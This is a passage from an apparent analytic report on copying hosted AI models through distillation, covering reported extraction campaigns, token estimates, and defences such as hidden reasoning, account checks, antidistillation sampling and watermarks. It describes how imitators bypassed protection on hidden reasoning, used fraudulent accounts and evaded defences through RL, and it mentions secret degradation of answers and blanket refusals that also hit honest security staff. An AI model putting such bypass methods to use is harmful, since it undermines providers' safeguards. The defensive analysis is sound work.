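Suppose a provider earns $500 million a year by giving customers open access to an agent's steps, with a 30% chance of extraction that would cost it $1 billion. Its expected profit is $200 million. If selling only finished work earned $350 million and cut the chance to 5%, the expected profit would rise to $300 million. If extraction would cost only $400 million, open access would be better, with an expected profit of $380 million compared with $330 million for selling only finished work. The estimated cost of extraction should include only the profit the provider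 loses because of it, not what it would have lost anyway to falling prices and independent competitors.

Selling finished work is most attractive when customers can judge the result without seeing the steps, as with a translation or a repaired program that passes its tests. It appeals much less to a software company that wants to supervise the agent or run it on its own machines. To hide the steps, the provider has to run the environment itself. This needn't be expensive, since Anthropic charges only $0.08 an hour for a hosted agent session, plus tokens. Persuading customers to move their code and records to the provider's machines is likely to be harder.

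Keeping a model internal gives up all of its direct sales. Because prices fall fastest just after a new level of performance appears, a provider that delays release by even one quarter may miss the most profitable period. Keeping the model internal makes commercial sense only if it is worth more inside the company, for example by speeding up research, or if a copy would do unusually large damage. Epoch AI notes that leading laboratories could keep their most powerful models to themselves or choose who may use them. Lambert thought in February 2026 that no leading laboratory would soon risk withdrawing general access for developers.

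The provider can also keep its strongest model private and use it to train a cheaper one for sale. Lambert says leading laboratories already use internal models to produce training data this way. Customers get much of the stronger model's ability at a lower price, and an imitator can copy only the weaker model. The strategy works best when the private model's remaining advantage is in work that few customers would pay for yet.

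## Checking the estimate against reported campaigns

Providers report that several companies are already trying to copy hosted models, as we would expect if copying is as cheap as these estimates suggest. Reports of these attempts let an assessor compare an estimate with what real imitators collected. But nearly all the reports come from the models' owners or the US government, and outsiders can't inspect the traffic behind them.

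### Reported campaigns and their size

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot (which makes the Kimi models), and just over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic linked the accounts to the laboratories through network addresses, request data and infrastructure, and in some cases other companies had seen the same activity. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

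Later campaigns were larger. According to a Reuters story carried by Euronext, Anthropic told US senators in June that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, using almost 25,000 accounts. That is an average of about 26 exchanges per account per day. The billing task takes 40 requests, so an account sending 26 a day could easily pass for an ordinary customer's.

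Anthropic's threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers December 2025 to August 2026. A wire story carried by WDEZ says seven Chinese laboratories were involved. The report also describes a new arrangement in which, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*, Moonshot forwarded nearly 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as Kimi's. Inc. Russia adds that this took ten days, that Anthropic linked over 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot, and that DeepSeek redirected over 12.1 million requests in 14 days of July. Forwarding requests gives an imitator realistic tasks at no cost, which is valuable if, as Lambert thinks, good prompts are often harder to get than answers.

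Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a smaller campaign, of over 100,000 prompts, that tried to make Gemini return its full reasoning instead of a summary. Google says its systems recognised the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning. It named no company, and attributed extraction attempts in general to private firms and researchers around the world.

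The US government made the broadest accusation, in the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026). The agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies list the models that most of the companies used and the skills they wanted, but don't say how much most of the companies extracted. Anthropic and the agencies both say that the companies they accuse used resellers and large numbers of accounts to hide their activity.

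### What the imitators wanted

The table uses the providers' descriptions to sort the campaigns by whether the imitator wanted the model's reasoning, its actions, or its judgement of other models' work. It omits Alibaba's campaign because the published accounts don't break down its targets.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Reasoning text | Agent actions | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, reported February 2026 | Over 150,000 | Yes | Not listed | Yes |
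| Moonshot, reported February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | In a later phase | Yes | Not listed |
| MiniMax, reported February 2026 | Over 13 million | Not listed | Yes | Not listed |
| Unnamed, against Gemini | Over 100,000 | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |
| Moonshot, May to July 2026 | Over 23 million | Yes | Not stated | Not listed |
| DeepSeek, July 2026 | Over 12.1 million | Yes | Probably | Not listed |

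About 99% of the exchanges in the February accusations came from MiniMax and Moonshot, which mainly wanted agent work such as coding and using software tools. Moonshot also wanted data analysis and computer vision, and Anthropic didn't say how many exchanges went to each capability. Still, these companies clearly had some use for Claude's output even with its reasoning hidden. This fits the experiments in which student models improved after training on an agent's actions alone.

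The imitators also kept trying to get the reasoning. According to Inc. Russia, Moonshot and DeepSeek saved some of the redirected conversations and later extracted Claude's reasoning from them by bypassing Anthropic's protection. They probably would not have done this if actions had been enough, although the extra step may have taken little effort once they had the conversations. The NSA, CISA and FBI also list reasoning among the things MiniMax took from Claude and Gemini in late 2025, so the blank in the table may only mean that Anthropic saw a different part of MiniMax's work. Z.AI had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026 to develop its models' reasoning, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

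In its earlier campaign, DeepSeek used Claude itself for a form of trace inversion, asking it to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Reasoning of this kind, written towards a known answer, lowered Qwen3-8B's scores in the experiments by Lee, Lee and colleagues. DeepSeek may have filtered the results or used them only for weaker student models, but an assessor shouldn't count such text as Claude's hidden reasoning.

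Of the reported campaigns, only DeepSeek's included grading. The example RL run described earlier needed 800,000 grades, more than five times the total number of exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February. With so few exchanges, DeepSeek could have run a small experiment or trained its own judge, which is consistent with Lambert's doubts about using strong models as teachers during RL.

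Some of the demand doesn't fit any of the three columns. In a letter to the House committee on competition with China on 12 February 2026, quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI said Chinese companies had moved beyond extracting reasoning to a series of steps that included generating synthetic data, cleaning data on a large scale, and a form of preference training. Anthropic also reports that imitators used Claude to write tens of thousands of tasks for RL. In all of this work, the imitators want the visible output itself, so hiding the model's reasoning offers almost no protection.

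### Buying other people's conversations

A company can also obtain Claude's output without contacting Anthropic. In an investigation for ChinaTalk, Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, found that some resellers in the Chinese market charged as little as 10% of the official price for access, and that their buyers included professors, students, tech workers and hobbyists. Qian suggests that logs of these buyers' conversations may now be bought and sold. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off* states more firmly that sellers collect users' prompts and outputs and resell them as training data.

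At least one laboratory seems to have bought such records. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026), Anthropic says that the Chinese company SenseTime used Claude transcripts bought from data vendors. SenseTime would not have needed a Claude account, and Anthropic would have seen only the original users' traffic.

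No one has published a measurement of this trade, but it could plausibly supply enough material to copy a narrow skill. CNAS found that the largest Claude reseller on Chinese online marketplaces had completed over 50,000 transactions. If each transaction led to one saved coding task, the reseller would have about 20 times as many trajectories as Lù and Reddy used to train their web agent. Resellers can also sell the same records to several laboratories, and closing the original accounts does not delete them.

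Bought logs may also be inauthentic. Qian found that some sellers substitute a different model for the one the customer paid for, so a laboratory might pay for Claude's work and train on the output of a much weaker model.

The resale market also lowers the cost estimate. At a tenth of the list price, 100,000 billing tasks would cost about $25,000 instead of $253,000, and collecting 200 billion visible tokens would cost $6.8 million instead of $68 million. An imitator might not find that much genuine output at the lowest price, but an assessor who uses only list prices will probably overestimate what a determined buyer pays.

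### Estimating the number of tokens

Anthropic counted exchanges rather than tokens. Lambert made the best-known conversion in Interconnects by assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. MiniMax and Moonshot together had 16.4 million exchanges, so the calculation is

16.4 million × 10,000 = 164 billion

16.4 million × 25,000 = 410 billion

He rounded this to 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to meaningfully improve a model's later training. CNAS applied the same method to Google's 100,000 prompts and got 1 to 2.5 billion tokens.

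The result depends almost entirely on what counts as an exchange, which Anthropic didn't define. In the billing task, a single request produces about 850 tokens, 100 of them visible, while the whole task produces 34,000, of which 4,000 are visible. If MiniMax and Moonshot did work of this kind, the visible text they received would be about

- 1.6 billion tokens if an exchange is one request and its reply
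- 66 billion tokens if an exchange is a whole task.

Conversations with long written answers would contain more usable text, and an imitator who bypassed the protection on the model's reasoning could also use some of the hidden tokens. But Lambert's range is better read as the possible size of the traffic than as the amount of usable training text. Taken literally, the agencies' phrase "billions of tokens over millions of requests" would imply only about a thousand tokens per request, though it is too vague to be conclusive.

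CNAS uses Lambert's range to argue that even if the tokens were divided among the three laboratories, each share would exceed DeepSeek R1's entire SFT dataset by orders of magnitude. An equal division gives each laboratory 50 to 133 billion tokens, which is 8 to 21 times R1's 6.4 billion. The actual division was far from equal, and by Lambert's method DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens, fewer than R1's dataset contained. Lambert expected these exchanges to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model, and thought a small team had probably collected them without much of the company knowing.

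### Whether volume shows benefit

The NSA, CISA and FBI conclude from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of the six companies' model development. This inference is weak because a company may later discard data it collects, and some of the reported traffic was never primarily training data. For example, the agencies report that MiniMax's engineers used Claude Code to write and check the company's software. Most of the requests that Moonshot and DeepSeek redirected in the summer presumably also served to answer paying customers, since the companies saved only some of them for training.

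CNAS makes a better argument, that skilled firms in a fiercely competitive market would be making a remarkable mistake if they kept running these campaigns without benefiting. This is reasonable, but it shows only that the firms expect the benefit to exceed the cost. By Lambert's method, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges come to 130 to 325 billion tokens. At $20 per million, the current output price of Claude Opus 5.5, they would cost $2.6 million to $6.5 million, excluding input tokens. That is about 2% to 5% of the $141 million that MiniMax spent on R&D computing over a year, so even a fairly small improvement would justify the expense.

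CNAS also cites two people with knowledge of the Chinese industry. Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, said that Chinese AI companies must end their "reliance on shortcuts", and Zhang Chi, a former ByteDance engineer, appeared to confirm that the practice is widespread. They provide evidence that it happens and that insiders think it matters, but neither of them estimates the gain.

Measuring the gain directly would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS explains that nobody outside the companies can do this, because it would take the Chinese developer's original model, its private training data, the distilled data, and hundreds of millions of dollars for computing. The distilled data is also scattered across the records of several American companies. The answer might soon be out of date, because help with grading a 10,000-token problem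 could be worth much less, or much more, than help with grading a 10-million-token problem.

Comparing finished models doesn't solve the problem either. Chinese models come closer to American ones on software and science tests than on abstract puzzles. This could be because software and science skills are easier to distil, or because Chinese companies put their limited computing power into commercially useful work. A company can also pick up some of Claude's habits without sending Claude any requests, by training on another Chinese model that was trained on Claude.

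Controlled experiments on public models are the main alternative. CNAS cites limited measurements by Epoch AI in which distillation meaningfully improved scores on particular tests. The clearest result came from a Qwen student trained on R1's visible reasoning, so it is weak evidence of what MiniMax could learn from Claude's actions. The experiments with GPT-5.6 Luna's actions are closer to the reported campaigns, but they used small students and a few thousand trajectories at most.

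Even US officials have described the benefit differently. In an April memorandum, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that the copies do not reproduce the full abilities of American models but let foreign companies sell similar ones more cheaply, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Lambert, in Interconnects, considers Anthropic's concern fair but doubts that distillation is a crucial factor in the Chinese laboratories' results. He also warns against assuming that a student model can't surpass its teacher, since Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus, which he thinks helped train it.

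The reported campaigns are therefore much better evidence that people want a hosted model's output than of how much they gain from it. An assessor can use the campaigns to raise the estimated chance that someone will attempt extraction, but should still use experiments to estimate the benefit.

### Denials and counter-accusations

The Chinese government rejects the accusations. Its Commerce Ministry said there was "no factual or legal basis" for them and threatened countermeasures, according to NDTV Profit. Liu Chang, a Chinese embassy spokesperson, called the agencies' advisory a "deliberate attack" on the development of China's AI industry (Shepard, 2026, *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*). The six companies named in the advisory did not immediately respond to requests for comment. Moonshot declined to comment on Anthropic's September report, and DeepSeek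 and Xiaomi, which Anthropic also accused, did not reply.

These denials are general, so an assessor has little to weigh against the detailed claims about accounts and traffic. Anthropic describes its evidence but has not released the underlying records. It also has an interest in the outcome, since it sells the models in question and used its February post to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China. Its attribution is still fairly credible, because it can see the requests and has reported specific companies, dates and quantities that those companies could dispute.

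Critics also object that American companies do the same things. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns to copy American* reports that Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its models. Computer Weekly cites the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay to settle a lawsuit over more than seven million pirated books, and the copyright cases against OpenAI. The pirated books have no bearing on whether MiniMax or Moonshot distilled Claude, but Musk's admission matters to an assessor because it means an American competitor with lawful access to a hosted model may be as likely to train on its output as a foreign one.

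### Kimi K3 and the dates in the advisory

The agencies' most specific claim about a recent model is that Moonshot extracted significant Claude Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3. Kratsios made a similar claim in July, shortly after the launch. Researchers objected that there was no evidence for it, and some pointed to K3's own technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Lambert wrote in his natolambert newsletter that, given the timeline, Fable 5 probably had no impact on K3 as a teacher.

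The timing was tight. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* dates the restriction of Fable 5 to 12 June, so Moonshot could have collected some data before then. It presented K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, more than a month later, on 16 July, according to The Insider's Russian-language story *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. The data would have come far too late to shape K3's pre-training, but a round of fine-tuning can take much less time. According to Lambert, though, such fine-tuning is normally the start of a long process of data filtering and RL, and there was little time left for that.

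Both sides could therefore be partly right if Moonshot added some Fable 5 data near the end of training but gained little from it. The agencies don't say how much data they consider significant, when Moonshot collected it, or at what stage of training Moonshot used it.

The evidence that K3 learned from some version of Claude is stronger. Users found that K3 sometimes introduced itself as Claude, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that it did so in a significant share of its answers. Lambert explains that a model picks up such phrases when SFT trains it to predict text that regularly contains them, and thinks this would probably require Claude's reasoning as well as its answers. But the name isn't enough to identify which Claude model the text came from, or whether Moonshot obtained it directly. Anthropic's figures are evidence for Opus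 at least as much as for Fable, since most of the customer requests that Moonshot redirected went to Opus. Kratsios also said that Moonshot had acquired servers with restricted Nvidia chips, which would be another explanation for K3's strong results.

The advisory's section on DeepSeek has a plainer problem with dates. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled 12 American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. But V3 came out in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025 (Fortune, 2025), and eight of the 12 models hadn't been released by then. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, the two Gemini 2.5 previews that spring, Claude Sonnet 4 in May, Grok 4 in July, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in August, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, after the agencies' stated period had ended.

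DeepSeek released updated versions of both models during 2025, and the agencies may have meant those. That would explain several entries but not Sonnet 4.5, and the advisory describes R1 as released in early 2025. The Moonshot list is also questionable as a record of wrongdoing, because it includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download with its reasoning visible. The agencies may well have good evidence that DeepSeek and Moonshot used many of these models at some point, but an assessor shouldn't use the lists to work out which teacher contributed to which student, and especially not to credit R1's original performance to models that came out after it.

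## Choosing defences and counting their costs

A provider has to choose its defences without knowing how much Moonshot or DeepSeek gained from Claude. It can still compare what an imitator would lose under each defence with what honest customers would lose, as they usually rely on the same features.

### Showing customers less

The defence with the smallest drawback is to stop sending reasoning summaries. In the experiments with GPT-5.6 Luna, student models trained on actions alone scored 7 to 15 points lower than those also trained on summaries. Customers lose a quick account of what the agent is doing, though the summaries were sometimes wrong or empty.

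Hiding the reasoning but showing summaries of it is a much weaker defence than it looks. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, tried a simple form of trace inversion on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini, using a weak model to expand each summary and answer into plausible reasoning. They trained a Llama student with 3 billion weights on the result, then trained it further with RL. It then performed about as well as a student trained on the full hidden reasoning. In a parallel test with an open teacher, the student trained on expanded summaries was behind the one trained on full reasoning until RL closed the gap. RL can evidently make up for rough initial training data. The students were small and the tests covered only mathematics, but a provider that tests its defences only against students trained without RL will probably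 overrate them.

Anthropic has also begun to shorten what its agents write between commands. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of the company's document, a smaller Claude model paraphrases any such passage of 50 to 500 tokens. Anthropic tested its defences by fine-tuning base models on transcripts from the live service. The gains from this training fell clearly in agentic coding and cybersecurity, but the results in biology were mixed. Anthropic described the defences as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate bypass.

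Selling only finished work also hides the agent's intermediate steps from the customer. This works best against outsiders, who lack the code and tests needed to reconstruct those steps. However, it also prevents honest customers from stopping the agent partway through a mistake.

Keeping the reasoning on the provider's servers only removes the encrypted copy. It does not hide the agent's actions, and some organisations object to the reasoning being stored there.

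### Checking identity and limiting volume

Anthropic has tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that imitators most often used to open fraudulent accounts. The students and small companies who use those routes honestly now face more checks.

A limit on each account does little by itself. An imitator could collect 100,000 billing tasks by running four on each of 25,000 accounts, roughly the number of accounts in the campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba. Identity checks help by making accounts more expensive. If a stricter check raised the black-market price of an account from $2 to $20 (both figures are invented), 25,000 accounts would cost $500,000 instead of $50,000. The higher figure is about twice the list price of the tasks. But CNAS points out that imitators can buy other people's credentials, and a company that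 buys an honest customer's logs needs no account.

### Detecting unusual use

The US agencies suggest watching for several signs, according to Help Net Security, including use with no idle periods, new subscriptions that quickly reach their maximum, and coordinated behaviour across many accounts. Some honest customers also show these signs. For example, a company that runs coding agents overnight has no idle periods.

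Because extraction is rare, even a good test mostly flags honest accounts. Suppose that 1 account in 10,000 belongs to an imitator, and that a test catches 95% of those accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Among a million accounts, the result is:

| | Imitators' accounts | Honest accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 989,901 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 |

The test produces about 105 false alarms for each imitator it catches, so less than 1% of flagged accounts belong to imitators. For half the flags to be right, the test could wrongly flag only about one honest account in 10,500. Applying a second test with the same error rates to the flagged accounts would leave about 90 imitators and 100 honest customers, but only if the two tests' mistakes were unrelated. Two tests that both respond to heavy overnight use would tend to flag the same honest companies.

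Looking at groups of accounts works better. Anthropic found that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times. Tens of thousands of variations on a request for a data analysis, sent from hundreds of linked accounts, are strong evidence of extraction. Javaheri and colleagues also favour this approach, because a single request for a proof looks the same whether it comes from a mathematician or from someone trying to copy the model. They think existing systems of this kind mostly find campaigns after they have happened.

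To compare requests over time, a provider has to store them. Anthropic is moving towards 30-day retention for its most capable models, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, chiefly to detect cyberattacks and weapons work spread over many requests. A provider could presumably use the same records to detect extraction. Customers who chose the service because it stored nothing would have to accept the change or leave.

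### Altering reasoning so that it teaches badly

Researchers have also tried to produce text that is useful to read but harmful to train on. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, do this while the teacher is writing. They use a small proxy model to stand in for the unknown student, and calculate the direction g in which a change to the proxy's weights θ would make it worse at a chosen task. For each possible next token v, they then compute

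Δ(v) = [log p(v | θ + εg) − log p(v | θ)] / ε

where ε is a small number. Δ is positive for tokens that a slightly damaged proxy would be more likely to write. The teacher picks its next token with probability proportional to

exp(log p_teacher(v)/τ + λΔ(v))

where τ is the usual temperature and λ sets the strength of the defence. Suppose the temperature is 1, the teacher is equally likely to write either of two words, and λΔ is 0.7 for one and 0 for the other. The first word's probability rises from 50% to about 67%. Each token takes two extra runs of the proxy.

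With a teacher of 7 billion weights, this method could push a student below its untrained score while the teacher still scored 70%. Raising the temperature, which makes the text more random, had the same effect on the student only once the teacher's score had dropped to 20%. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) describes the trade-off as about a 40% loss of accuracy for the student and a 20% loss for the teacher, which few customers would accept in a model they pay for.

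Li, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *DOGe*, retrain only the teacher's last layer, which turns its internal numbers into scores for each token. The training in effect minimises

ordinary training loss − λ × m × divergence from proxy students

The divergence measures how far the teacher's token probabilities are from those of the proxies. The mask m is 1 for reasoning tokens and 0 for the final answer, so training pushes only the reasoning away from what students would predict. One defended teacher gained 1.5 points on the school mathematics test GSM8K and lost 2.4 on a science test. A Llama student with 1 billion weights scored 12.9 points lower than a comparison student on GSM8K and 20.8 lower on harder mathematics. The paper describes the comparison student both as one that learned from the undefended teacher and as an untrained one, so it isn't clear whether students of the defended teacher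 did worse than untrained students.

The results are also sensitive to λ. Raising it to just over three times its default value brought the accuracy of both teacher and student close to zero. In one failure, the teacher mixed languages and wrote meaningless reasoning, yet still gave the right answer. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) warns that a test of the teacher's accuracy will miss this kind of damage, which matters to anyone who reads the reasoning.

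Imitators can get around both methods. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) reports that a smaller model can pick out the altered text, so an imitator can discard it. RL also repairs much of the harm to the student. Javaheri and colleagues applied antidistillation sampling at strengths that cut the teacher's performance by 10% and 30%. After RL, students trained on the altered text had almost caught up with a student trained on normal text. The harm lasted only when the teacher lost 86% of its performance, which left it a bad teacher.

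These methods do very little for a service that already hides its reasoning, because the customer never receives the text they alter. The customer sees mostly commands and finished work, which have to be correct. An agent can't disguise the command that runs the billing program's tests without risking that the tests won't run. The provider could alter progress notes and code comments, but a student model can learn from the actions without them.

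*Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) is closer to this situation, since its defence changes the style of the final text. The defence adjusts the model's internal numbers as the model writes, and would do so only for users the provider judges illegitimate. According to the paper, any defence of this kind risks making the conversation less natural. Style also matters much less in a patch than in an essay.

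Refusing requests in a whole field is a cruder defence, but it can work. Javaheri and colleagues note that Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards on Claude Fable 5 reportedly stopped a rival from using the model to improve its own cyber abilities. As a result of such safeguards, honest security staff also get refusals or answers from a weaker model.

### Secretly altering answers for suspected accounts

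The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that providers subtly alter the responses they give to suspected distillation campaigns. According to Help Net Security, a provider could vary its style, present correct information by a different route, limit the depth of reasoning, or send requests to a less capable model without telling the customer. Once the provider has confirmed a campaign, it could alter the responses more freely. The agencies also suggest adding controlled noise to outputs, and accept that this can make a model less accurate.

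In the detection example, a provider that acted on every flag would secretly alter its service to 9,999 honest customers to reach 95 imitators. Different wording would do most of the honest customers little harm, but switching them to a weaker model would leave them paying for work they didn't receive, much like the customers of resellers who substitute a cheaper model. If the agent then failed to repair the billing program, the company couldn't tell whether the fault was too hard to fix or the provider had intervened.

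Imitators can notice such countermeasures more easily than honest customers can. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that the Chinese companies already run quality checks to detect them. A company with thousands of accounts can also send the same task from several of them and compare the results, while an honest customer normally has one account and no reason to suspect anything.

A flag should therefore lead only to steps that the customer can see and challenge, such as an identity check, a temporary limit or an openly labelled switch to another model. Secret changes make sense only after investigators have used other evidence to link an account to a campaign. Even then, closing the account is simpler unless the provider wants to keep watching it. The agencies rightly add that providers should disclose such changes to safety researchers and outside evaluators, who would otherwise be testing a different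 model from the one they intended.

Anthropic announced a related hidden measure when it released Fable 5 in June. Willison (2026), in *10th June 2026*, quotes the company as saying that it would limit the model's help with developing competing AI models without making this visible. Anthropic expected the measure to affect about 0.03% of traffic, in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, but said its interventions against distillation attempts would be visible. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* calls the hidden safeguards the damaging part of the release, while accepting that Anthropic was entitled to use filters that notify users when triggered. Anthropic's current developer guide lists help with building competing models among its labelled refusals, so at least some of these requests are now refused openly.

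### Marking outputs to trace copies

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's output. It can help prove that someone trained on the text but, as *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) points out, it doesn't stop them from doing so.

Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, explain one standard method. A secret key and the few preceding tokens determine a number R between 0 and 1 for each candidate token v. The software picks the token with the largest value of

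R_v^(1/p_v)

where p_v is the model's own probability for that token. Across different keys, each token still appears as often as it normally would. Someone with the key can recompute R for every token in a text and add up −ln(1 − R). Unmarked text averages 1 per token. A marked choice between two equally likely tokens averages 1.5, while a token that the model was certain to write averages 1 and provides no evidence.

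This makes code hard to mark. If 60 of the 600 tokens in the billing patch were even choices between two tokens, the expected total would be 630. Unmarked text would average 600 with a standard deviation of about 24, so a total of 630 could easily occur by chance. In 600 tokens of prose with 300 such choices, the expected total would be 750, about six standard deviations above the unmarked average.

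Future Claude models will carry a watermark from the same family, which Anthropic adopted to comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) confirms that the mark is sparser in code and unreliable in short passages, and that a complete rewrite removes it. The mark carries no information about the customer, so if it turned up in a rival's model, Anthropic would have evidence that Claude's text was in the training data but wouldn't know which account had supplied it.

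Some watermarks do survive training. Sander and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen student on roughly 2,000 to 2,400 reasoning traces from a watermarked teacher. All three watermarks they tried were easy to detect in the student, including the one that Claude's watermark is based on. For TextSeal, the odds of a signal that strong arising by chance were about 1 in 10¹⁰⁹. Students learned about as well from watermarked traces as from unmarked ones, with GSM8K scores rising from 64.5% to between 75% and 80%.

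That evidence is strong, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers had the text on which the student trained and could see which token the student preferred at each point. A provider that had kept its own outputs could do the same with a competitor's downloadable model, but probably not with one the competitor hosts. The student had also trained on full reasoning, and the researchers looked for the mark straight after fine-tuning, before further training could weaken it.

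*Radioactive Feedback* (2026) found that student models picked up a detectable pattern from a teacher model even when it gave them only numerical scores. The pattern remained after continued training, though deliberate attempts to remove it weakened it further. This could help a provider trace an imitator who uses its model as a grader.

*Sequential Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that a watermark in an agent's choice of words largely disappears when a decision becomes a short command. Researchers have therefore put the watermark in the agent's behaviour instead. *Watermarking LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) adds harmless extra actions, such as checking that a file exists after creating it, to agent records that contain a secret phrase. An agent trained on those records tends to repeat the extra actions when it sees the phrase. This method suits dataset publishers better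 than it suits Anthropic or OpenAI, whose customers write their own prompts and would pay for every extra action.

Other schemes place the mark in the agent's choices between equivalent actions, such as which of two files to read first. *TRACE* (2026) marks only the visible record of actions, so it would work even with the reasoning hidden. But *Session-Bound Behavioral Watermarking for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) warns that an attacker who collects enough marked records might learn the preferences and forge them, making the owner appear responsible for something its agent never did. A provider should treat a mark in a competitor's model as a reason to investigate, and look for supporting account records or payments.

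*Asking Back* (2026) proposes marking a model through its conversational habits, such as asking the user a question. Kimi K3's habit of introducing itself as Claude was an accidental mark of this kind.

### What each company in the chain can see

Detection and marking both depend on who handles the request. CNAS distinguishes between the content of the prompts, the customer's identity, the network the request comes from, and the customer's behaviour over time. The table is a simplified version of CNAS's account, with the sale of logs added.

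| Route | Who can read the requests | Who can identify the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Directly from the developer | The developer | The developer |
| Through a cloud company | The cloud company, and the developer only if data is shared | The cloud company |
| Through a commercial router such as OpenRouter | The router and the model's host | Mainly the router |
| Through routing software the customer runs | The model's host | The host, unless the customer uses false or bought credentials |
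| Through an unauthorised reseller | The model's host, and often the reseller | At most the reseller |
| From a seller of logs | The original provider, when the work was done | At most the seller |

A commercial router lets software developers reach many companies' models through one service. It can split an extraction campaign among several hosts, so no host sees all of it. Unauthorised resellers also mix extraction with ordinary requests for translation or coding, though they can't hide the prompts from the company that runs the model.

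For cloud companies, protecting customers' privacy conflicts with helping developers detect extraction. Amazon Web Services (AWS) promised customers that it would not share their inputs and outputs with model developers. That promise is valuable to a bank or hospital, but it keeps Anthropic from seeing much of how its own model is used. This has since changed for at least one model. Classmethod's *I tried out Claude Fable 5* shows a developer switching on a setting called "provider_data_share" before using Fable 5 through AWS. *Bedrock Claude Fable Anthropic* (2026), a less authoritative blog post, says that this setting sends prompts and outputs to Anthropic, which keeps them for 30 days. Anthropic can then see more of an extraction campaign, but customers lose some of the privacy AWS had promised them.

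### Sharing information and using the law

Because a campaign can use several providers at once, CNAS wants them to exchange warnings quickly. Companies hesitate because sharing information with competitors may raise antitrust concerns, and because the Stored Communications Act restricts what providers may disclose about customers. In 2014, the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information should not raise antitrust concerns. CNAS wants similar guidance for distillation, and confirmation that the Act's existing exceptions cover signals such as account details and network addresses.

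CNAS also proposes that companies share a database of hashes, which are short codes computed from prompts, so they can spot matches without showing each other the text. An ordinary hash changes completely if one word changes, so the companies would need a type of hash that gives similar codes to similar prompts. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, already exchanges some information, but xAI wasn't a member in June. Honest customers would need a way to appeal, because a false alarm at one company could lock them out of several.

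The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued National Security and Technology Memorandum 4 (NSTM-4) on 23 April 2026. It described industrial-scale distillation campaigns, based mainly in China, and outlined government plans to help American companies and act against those responsible. The agencies' September advisory provides some of that help. The memorandum states policy and doesn't itself impose penalties on imitators.

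The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283, in April. The bill was still a proposal when CNAS published its report on 2 June, so an assessor should check its progress before counting on any penalty it would create.

Existing law applies to some of the people involved. CNAS thinks that using fraudulent credentials may amount to wire fraud or unauthorised computer access. Microsoft sued the operators of one reselling service in December 2024, but the defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom, which can make enforcement difficult. The Commerce Department could add resellers to its Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations. But the department doesn't treat access to a hosted model as a controlled export, so a listing might not oblige Anthropic or OpenAI to refuse a reseller's requests. CNAS recommends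 an emergency order from the president to close that gap, though a reseller could still reopen under another name.

### What customers lose when reasoning is hidden

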